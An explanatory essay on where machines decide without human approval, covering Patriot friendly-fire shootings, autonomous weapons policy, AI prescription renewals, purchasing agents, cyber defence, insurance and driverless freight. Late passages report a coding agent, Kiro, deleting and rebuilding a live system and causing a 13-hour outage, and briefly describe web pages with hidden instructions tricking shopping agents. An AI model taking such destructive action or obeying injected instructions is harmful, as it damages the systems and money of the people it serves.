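A ship's crew may have too little time to approve each shot at an incoming missile. A missile flying 5 metres above the sea stays below the horizon until it is about 28 kilometres from a radar mounted 20 metres up. From there it reaches the ship in about 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in less than 30 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. The Phalanx gun, a last resort, has an effective range of roughly 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile covers in five seconds and the faster one in a second and a half.

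The crew decides beforehand whether conditions justify automatic mode, and can switch it off. In the open sea, hardly anything except a missile flies straight at a warship that fast. Automatic mode is much more dangerous in a crowded sky, as the use of the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq showed.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar without hurting anyone.

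The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to findings published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, the Patriot's software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted broad criteria. The crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the airspace.

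The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on the Tornado. The investigators found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

People approved the launch against the Tornado, so the machine did not fire alone. But almost everything they knew came from the system whose output they were supposed to check. If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

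On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the event in *Army of None* (2018). The system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending to decide later whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, it could fire without another order.

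The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It criticised the poor identification of friendly aircraft and the weak links between units. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war.

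With numbers like these, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms can be false, as with fraud checks on card payments. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms for every nine real ones. The Board recommended giving operators more control, along with better displays and training. The Tornado case suggests that displays and communications matter at least as much as the extra control, because a crew with one minute and one source of information can do little except accept that information.

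### Proposed targets and drones that choose

Most of the recent argument about military AI concerns attacks, where the time pressure is often self-imposed. The Pentagon's Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to identify possible targets and suggest ways to strike them. People then decide whether to attack, which makes Maven different from an automatic gun.

Maven's speed can still weaken the human decision. An American intelligence official told Wired, according to Asia Times, that targeting output rose from fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the 2026 Iran war, or about one every 17 seconds. Checking each for ten minutes would take more than 100 eight-hour shifts a day. The figure doesn't show how many of the targets forces attacked or how long anyone spent on them, so it can't establish that the review was a formality.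 But a commander who wants real review needs enough reviewers, just as an insurer does with medical claims.

Some drones choose their own targets after launch. The Israeli Harpy, which several countries have bought since the 1990s, flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into a radar it finds. A person chooses the area and launches the drone but doesn't approve the radar it attacks.

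With many drones in Ukraine, the pilot picks a target on a video screen, and software steers the drone for the last stretch in case jamming cuts the connection. The pilot has approved the target, but once the connection is lost, she can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop.

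The directive allows such weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each shot, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attacks don't need this review. In most cases, then, the department approves a type of weapon and the conditions for using it, much as a trading firm approves a program.

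In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which affected suppliers' own restrictions. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might prove vital to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them.

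The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation that can shut a company out of defence work, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. Asia Times traces the dispute to Anthropic's concerns about the use of Claude in Venezuela.

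The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they didn't want Claude to run fully autonomous weapons at the time, but they disagreed about who should decide when that changes. The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But a developer may know better than a buyer where its model fails, which is a strong technical argument for Anthropic's position. "Any lawful use" is a weak safeguard against unreliable weapons if the law doesn't clearly forbid them.

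The United States and China also discussed the subject when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. China's broader account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither version settles whether a person must approve every strike or need only switch on a Phalanx or launch a Harpy.

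### Should countries ban autonomous weapons?

In 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Supporters of a ban argue that software can't reliably distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or recognise that a wounded soldier is trying to surrender. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, a court may struggle to hold anyone responsible, because the commander may not have foreseen the attack and the programmer may not have known about the war. Many supporters also think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a human, however accurate it is.

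Another worry is scale, because someone who launches 10,000 autonomous drones isn't limited to the number of strikes a person can approve in a day. Two opposing systems could also react to each other before anyone understood what was happening, as trading programs have done. In a war, no one can halt both sides the way an exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes.

Opponents reply that a ban on every weapon that fires without approval would outlaw Phalanx and leave ships' crews to die. The United States has resisted a binding treaty and argues that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Some researchers, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, think machines could eventually be better than soldiers at sparing civilians, because a robot has no fear or anger and can wait for better evidence without putting a soldier at risk. The Patriot crew's decision makes this argument worth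 taking seriously, although Arkin's robots would have to be far better at judging targets than the software that misidentified the Tornado.

Verifying compliance with the treaty may be the hardest problem. A drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval in minutes. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to make that change, since a drone that needs approval is useless once it loses contact. A country that kept to the treaty could be at a disadvantage against one that cheated.

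A treaty can be useful even if compliance can't be fully verified. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines helped to reduce their production and trade, although it has no routine inspections and several major powers never joined. The ICRC proposes a partial ban on autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those that target people and those whose effects the user can't adequately predict, and would restrict the rest by target, area and duration. This would prohibit a drone that hunts for people across a city, but could allow Phalanx, which fires at missiles in a small space for a short time.

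## Which domains are likely to move to autonomous decisions next?

Five tests help to predict where organisations will next let machines decide alone. Each comes from a case in which they already do.

| Test | Autonomy is more likely when | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | A person would answer too late | Cancelling a stale share price |
| Volume | Reviewing every case costs more than it saves | Card payments |
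| Checking the result | Software or a quick look can tell good work from bad | Code that has automated tests |
| Reversal | Someone can undo a mistake cheaply | A wrongly deleted post |
| Payer | A named party has to pay for errors | The eye test whose maker accepts liability |

Organisations have more reason to remove the person when decisions are urgent or numerous, and doing so is safer when decisions are easy to check and reverse. The effect of who bears the losses is less straightforward. An organisation that can leave others to bear the losses from its mistakes has more reason to automate, as with Australia's Robodebt scheme. But such schemes tend to end in court or in new laws, so autonomy is more likely to last where the organisation that chose it also bears the losses.

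### Prescription renewals

Utah's AI policy office can temporarily suspend a state rule so that a company can test a product. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using this arrangement to renew prescriptions with an AI chatbot. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the chatbot to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The chatbot can't start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, birth control pills and two blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

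The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, new illnesses and lab tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the software sends the renewal to her pharmacy, labelled as the work of an AI. If they don't, a doctor takes over. The pharmacist can also send any renewal back to a doctor.

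The agreement removes human approval in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each one afterwards, and from then on doctors review 5 to 10% a month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own checked in advance before it can move to the second stage, and the office has to approve the move. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if each counts as a group, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

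Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewing about 720. The first doctor agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and accepted all but about 22. The software sent the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in about 87 of them.

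The agreement rate is 97% when both doctors' reviews are counted, but this overstates agreement because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases and so could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun. In another Utah pilot, the company Legion renews psychiatric drugs, and agreement must exceed 98% before doctors stop checking in advance, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's first-review rate of 91% would fall well short of that, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

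About three months after the launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety at this scale, because if one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, 250 renewals would still have a 78% chance of causing none.

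The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it was live, and in April it called for an immediate suspension. It argued that every refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reconsiders the dose, checks for new side effects and interactions, and assesses whether the drug still works. Without this review, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was true, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later stages.

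Doctronic's better answer is that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the chatbot's questions may be more thorough than what many patients get now. But a doctor who renews without a conversation may still have the patient's records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to them. Refusing or delaying a renewal can do harm too, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner could have a stroke.

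Utah has dealt with the payer test more carefully than most. Doctronic must have malpractice cover for the AI or insure itself, and patients can still sue. Each renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name, even at the stages when no doctor sees it first. The state has promised not to discipline doctors merely for being named, but that promise doesn't bind a court. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) wants laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, and to require AI companies to carry insurance.

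The medical profession's opposition is probably the main obstacle. The AMA's conditions for tools that prescribe include working at the direction of the treating physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A chatbot that patients use instead of contacting their doctor doesn't meet that condition. Federal law is another risk, because a state can't waive federal rules if the Food and Drug Administration decides to intervene. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

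Utah has approved a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and chooses among pre-approved acne creams. A doctor approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, and then reviews the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after they are issued. By the reversal test, this may be a smaller step than automating renewals, even though the prescriptions are new, because the wrong acne cream usually means sore skin for a week or two, while the wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

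The sign to look for is Utah allowing prescriptions for one group of medicines to go to pharmacies without a doctor checking them first. As of August 2026, Doctronic was still in the first stage.

### Purchases by personal agents

A personal agent works across its owner's email, calendar and shopping accounts. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its version, Dots, to subscribers paying 20 dollars a month, and a Dot can buy things through any account its owner connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's rival, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

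OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent could buy things but asked before each purchase, and several of the browser agents described above do the same. This is sensible because most people buy only a few things a week, so confirming each one takes little effort. By the time and volume tests, they have hardly any reason to stop confirming, except for purchases that have to happen while they are busy or asleep, such as concert tickets that sell out in minutes.

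For those cases, payment companies need proof of what the owner agreed to in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. If the shopper is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price, which amounts to per-action approval. If she won't be there, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, which might let the agent buy a certain kettle if the price drops below 30 dollars before Friday. The agent can then complete the purchase alone, and the shop and the bank can check that it kept to her conditions. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a simpler protocol, which uses a payment token that works only at one shop and up to a set amount.

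A mandate can prove that the agent stayed within its limits, but not that it chose well. An agent that buys a kettle with the wrong plug for 29 dollars has still complied with its mandate. Purchases like this are usually easy to reverse because the owner can return the item, but plane tickets and gift cards are much harder to reverse.

The main obstacle to letting AI agents buy things on their own is deciding who pays for a purchase the customer didn't want. American rules protect cardholders and bank customers from unauthorised payments, but a bank could argue that a customer who connected her account to an agent authorised whatever it bought. She might blame the agent's developer, who might blame the shop whose web page contained hidden instructions to the agent.

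Small spending limits don't remove the danger from such attacks, because many people use the same agent. Suppose each of 10 million users lets an agent spend 50 dollars without asking, and a malicious page tricks one agent in 1,000. The attacker gets 500,000 dollars, although nobody loses more than 50. As with trading firms, somebody has to watch total spending across all users as well as each user's limit.

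The clearest sign of change would be a card network or an AI company promising to refund an agent's mistakes the way banks now refund fraud. People would then have much less reason to check each purchase.

### Cyber defence

Security software has acted without an analyst for years. Email filters hold back suspicious messages, antivirus programs quarantine files, and network services discard floods of junk traffic. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption can cut a computer off from the network or disable an account that an attacker seems to have taken over. Analysts investigate afterwards and can reconnect the computer.

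The argument for letting AI respond to network break-ins without human approval is mostly about time. The security company CrowdStrike measured how long criminals took to get from the first computer they broke into to another one on the same network. In 2024 the average was 48 minutes and the fastest was 51 seconds. An analyst who responds within ten minutes would beat the average attacker but not the fastest.

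Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents between September and November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre described these attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. This strengthens the case for automatic containment, because persistent attacks also produce more alerts overnight.

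It gives much less support to handing a whole network to an autonomous defender. The centre also said the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A company with unpatched servers should patch them before it buys an autonomous defender.

Automatic defences can do serious damage too. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. An attacker could also fake signs of a break-in on a shop's payment server to make the shop's own software shut the server down.

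The main obstacle to automatic isolation is the harm from false alarms on important machines. Wrongly isolating a laptop loses one employee an hour of work, while wrongly isolating a payment server stops the company from making sales. The company bears the loss whether the software acts wrongly or fails to act, so it has good reason to set the limits carefully. If companies let software isolate critical servers automatically, and not just laptops and user accounts, that would show they had come to trust these systems much more.

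### Insurance claims

Paying a claim automatically is easier to justify than refusing one. As with card payments, the company has its own reason to look for mistakes that lose it money, but customers have to challenge a wrong refusal themselves.

The cost rule given earlier shows where an insurer might set its limit. Suppose 2% of the claims that software would pay are invalid, and an adjuster's review costs 15 dollars per claim and catches every invalid one. On a 200-dollar claim, review saves only 4 dollars on average, so the insurer should pay without it. Review becomes worthwhile at 750 dollars, where 2% of the claim equals the 15-dollar cost. But fraudsters will learn where the limit is. If they raise the invalid share to 10%, the break-even point falls to 150 dollars, so the insurer has to keep checking a random sample of small claims.

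The American home insurer Lemonade shows how differently people react to automatic payments and automatic refusals. It has advertised that its software once paid a claim in three seconds. In its 2020 filing for a stock market listing, Lemonade said that the software settled about a third of claims by itself, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". In 2021, after a public row over how it analysed customers' videos, the company said it never let AI reject claims.

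Lawmakers also treat denials and approvals differently. Like California's SB 1120, newer laws in Texas and Arizona restrict health insurers' use of software to refuse care but leave approvals largely alone. TechTarget reports that the American Medical Association goes further and wants physicians to review coverage decisions based on AI.

If an insurer automates only the payments, every claim the software doesn't pay goes into a queue for staff to review. If the insurer then cuts its staff, customers in the queue could wait for months, and some would give up. This would have much the same effect as automatic refusals without breaking any rule against them. The best sign of responsible automation would be for an insurer to publish how long the remaining claims take, alongside the share it pays automatically.

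### Driverless freight

A truck at freeway speed can't wait for someone to approve its braking, so freight passes the time test for the same reason driverless taxis do. Freight companies also have a strong commercial motive. American truck drivers may drive for only 11 hours before a long rest, so one driver can't cover the thousand miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which take about 15 hours, without stopping for one.

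Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. It later added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso, and by early 2026 it had extended its network to Phoenix. Another company, Kodiak, runs driverless trucks that carry sand on private roads in the West Texas oil fields, where there is much less traffic.

Within weeks of Aurora's launch, the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it said the observer wasn't necessary for safety and wouldn't drive. A truck can still drive itself with an observer on board, but the company still has to pay for a person.

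By January 2026, Aurora had reported 250,000 driverless miles without a collision that it blamed on its system. That is far too few to show that the trucks are safer than human drivers. Large trucks in the United States are involved in roughly one injury crash per 3 million miles, so an average human driver would have about a 91% chance of driving that far without one. Aurora would need to drive more than 8 million miles without an injury crash before we could be reasonably confident that its rate is lower. Waymo's record can't substitute for those miles, because its crash comparison leaves out freeways, and a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car.

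Rules written for human drivers also hold back driverless trucks. When a truck breaks down, federal law requires the driver to put out warning triangles within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. Regulators refused in 2024 to let Aurora use flashing lights on the cab instead, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. Texas now requires operators of driverless vehicles to get state authorisation. California has moved towards allowing heavy driverless trucks, which it had banned, but it took Waymo's cars off its freeways in November 2026.

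Freight does fairly well on the payer test. Most interstate carriers must have at least 750,000 dollars of liability insurance, though a fatal crash can cost far more. The biggest obstacle is a lack of evidence, so the signs to watch for are trucks running without an observer and companies publishing their miles and crashes, as Waymo does.

### Pressure to keep people in control

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement covering human oversight and the disclosure of risks.

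This is unlikely to bring back approval of individual decisions. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, which has little to do with a small insurance claim. A bank that sets the threshold for its fraud software and can switch it off could also reasonably say that humans are in "control", even though nobody approves individual payments. Burnham also wants international principles before a British AI law, so companies have no new duty yet.

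Professional bodies have made more specific demands. In June 2026, the AMA adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". In November it followed with *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, whose answer was "Not AI". Doctors have a financial interest in this, because a chatbot would replace some paid appointments. But they also know better than most people what can go wrong with a repeat prescription, so their financial interest isn't a good reason to ignore their argument.

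Accidents have probably done more than speeches to restore human oversight. The Financial Times reported that an Amazon cloud service in China was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions, not the AI, but it made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, put human drivers back in its cars after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service about a year later.

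In both cases, the company brought people back for the kind of action that had gone wrong, and the rest of the industry kept automating.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have confidently predicted both too much autonomy and too little. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later, Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles, though with people ready to take over.

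In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at many kinds of image analysis, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also decide which scans to do, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the report. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. Even the autonomous eye test reached few patients in its first five years.

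Companies have tended to expect autonomy too early. In 2021 Aurora planned to launch its driverless trucks in late 2023, but it launched them more than a year late. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July 2026 Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. A month later, doctors were still checking every refill, and Utah had made the conditions stricter.

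Levy and Murnane underestimated the technology. Hinton judged it more accurately but treated one task as the whole job. The two companies underestimated how long it takes to collect evidence and get permission. Forecasts should therefore give at least as much weight to checking, reversal and liability as to what the software can do.

### A ranking of the five candidates

The ranking below is a judgement about how soon machines will handle most routine cases without human approval. Nobody has measured this, and someone who weighted the tests differently could reasonably choose another order.

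| Rank | Decision | Time for a person to answer | Volume | Checking the result | Reversal | Who pays for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolating a hacked laptop or account | Seconds or minutes | High | Usually possible within hours | Easy | The company that uses the software |
| 2 | Paying a small insurance claim | Days | High | Possible by sampling | Hard, but the loss is small | The insurer |
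| 3 | Buying goods within a preset limit | Usually hours | Low per person | Easy for the buyer | Usually easy | Unsettled |
| 4 | Renewing a low-risk prescription | Usually days | High | Hard, since harm may appear slowly | Depends on the drug | The AI company or its insurer |
| 5 | Driving a freight truck | Less than a second | Constant | Needs millions of miles | Impossible after a serious crash | The operator and its insurer |

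Cyber defence comes first because it does well on all five tests and companies already let AI act alone there. Small insurance payments fail the time test, since customers can wait a few days, but the insurer sets the limit and bears the loss, so it needs nobody else's permission to automate them.

Purchases would be more likely than insurance claims to become autonomous next if card networks agreed to cover AI agents' mistakes. Until then, confirmation is worth keeping, because a tap takes the buyer almost no effort and settles disputes about who authorised what.

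Prescription renewals and freight are harder to rank. Freight is ahead in first commercial use, since some trucks already drive themselves on public roads, while a doctor was still checking every Doctronic renewal in August. But autonomous renewals could expand faster, because Utah can extend them to thousands of patients by approving one group of medicines, starting with drugs that rarely do serious harm. A trucking company has to build and insure each vehicle, and a single fatal crash could take the whole fleet off the road.
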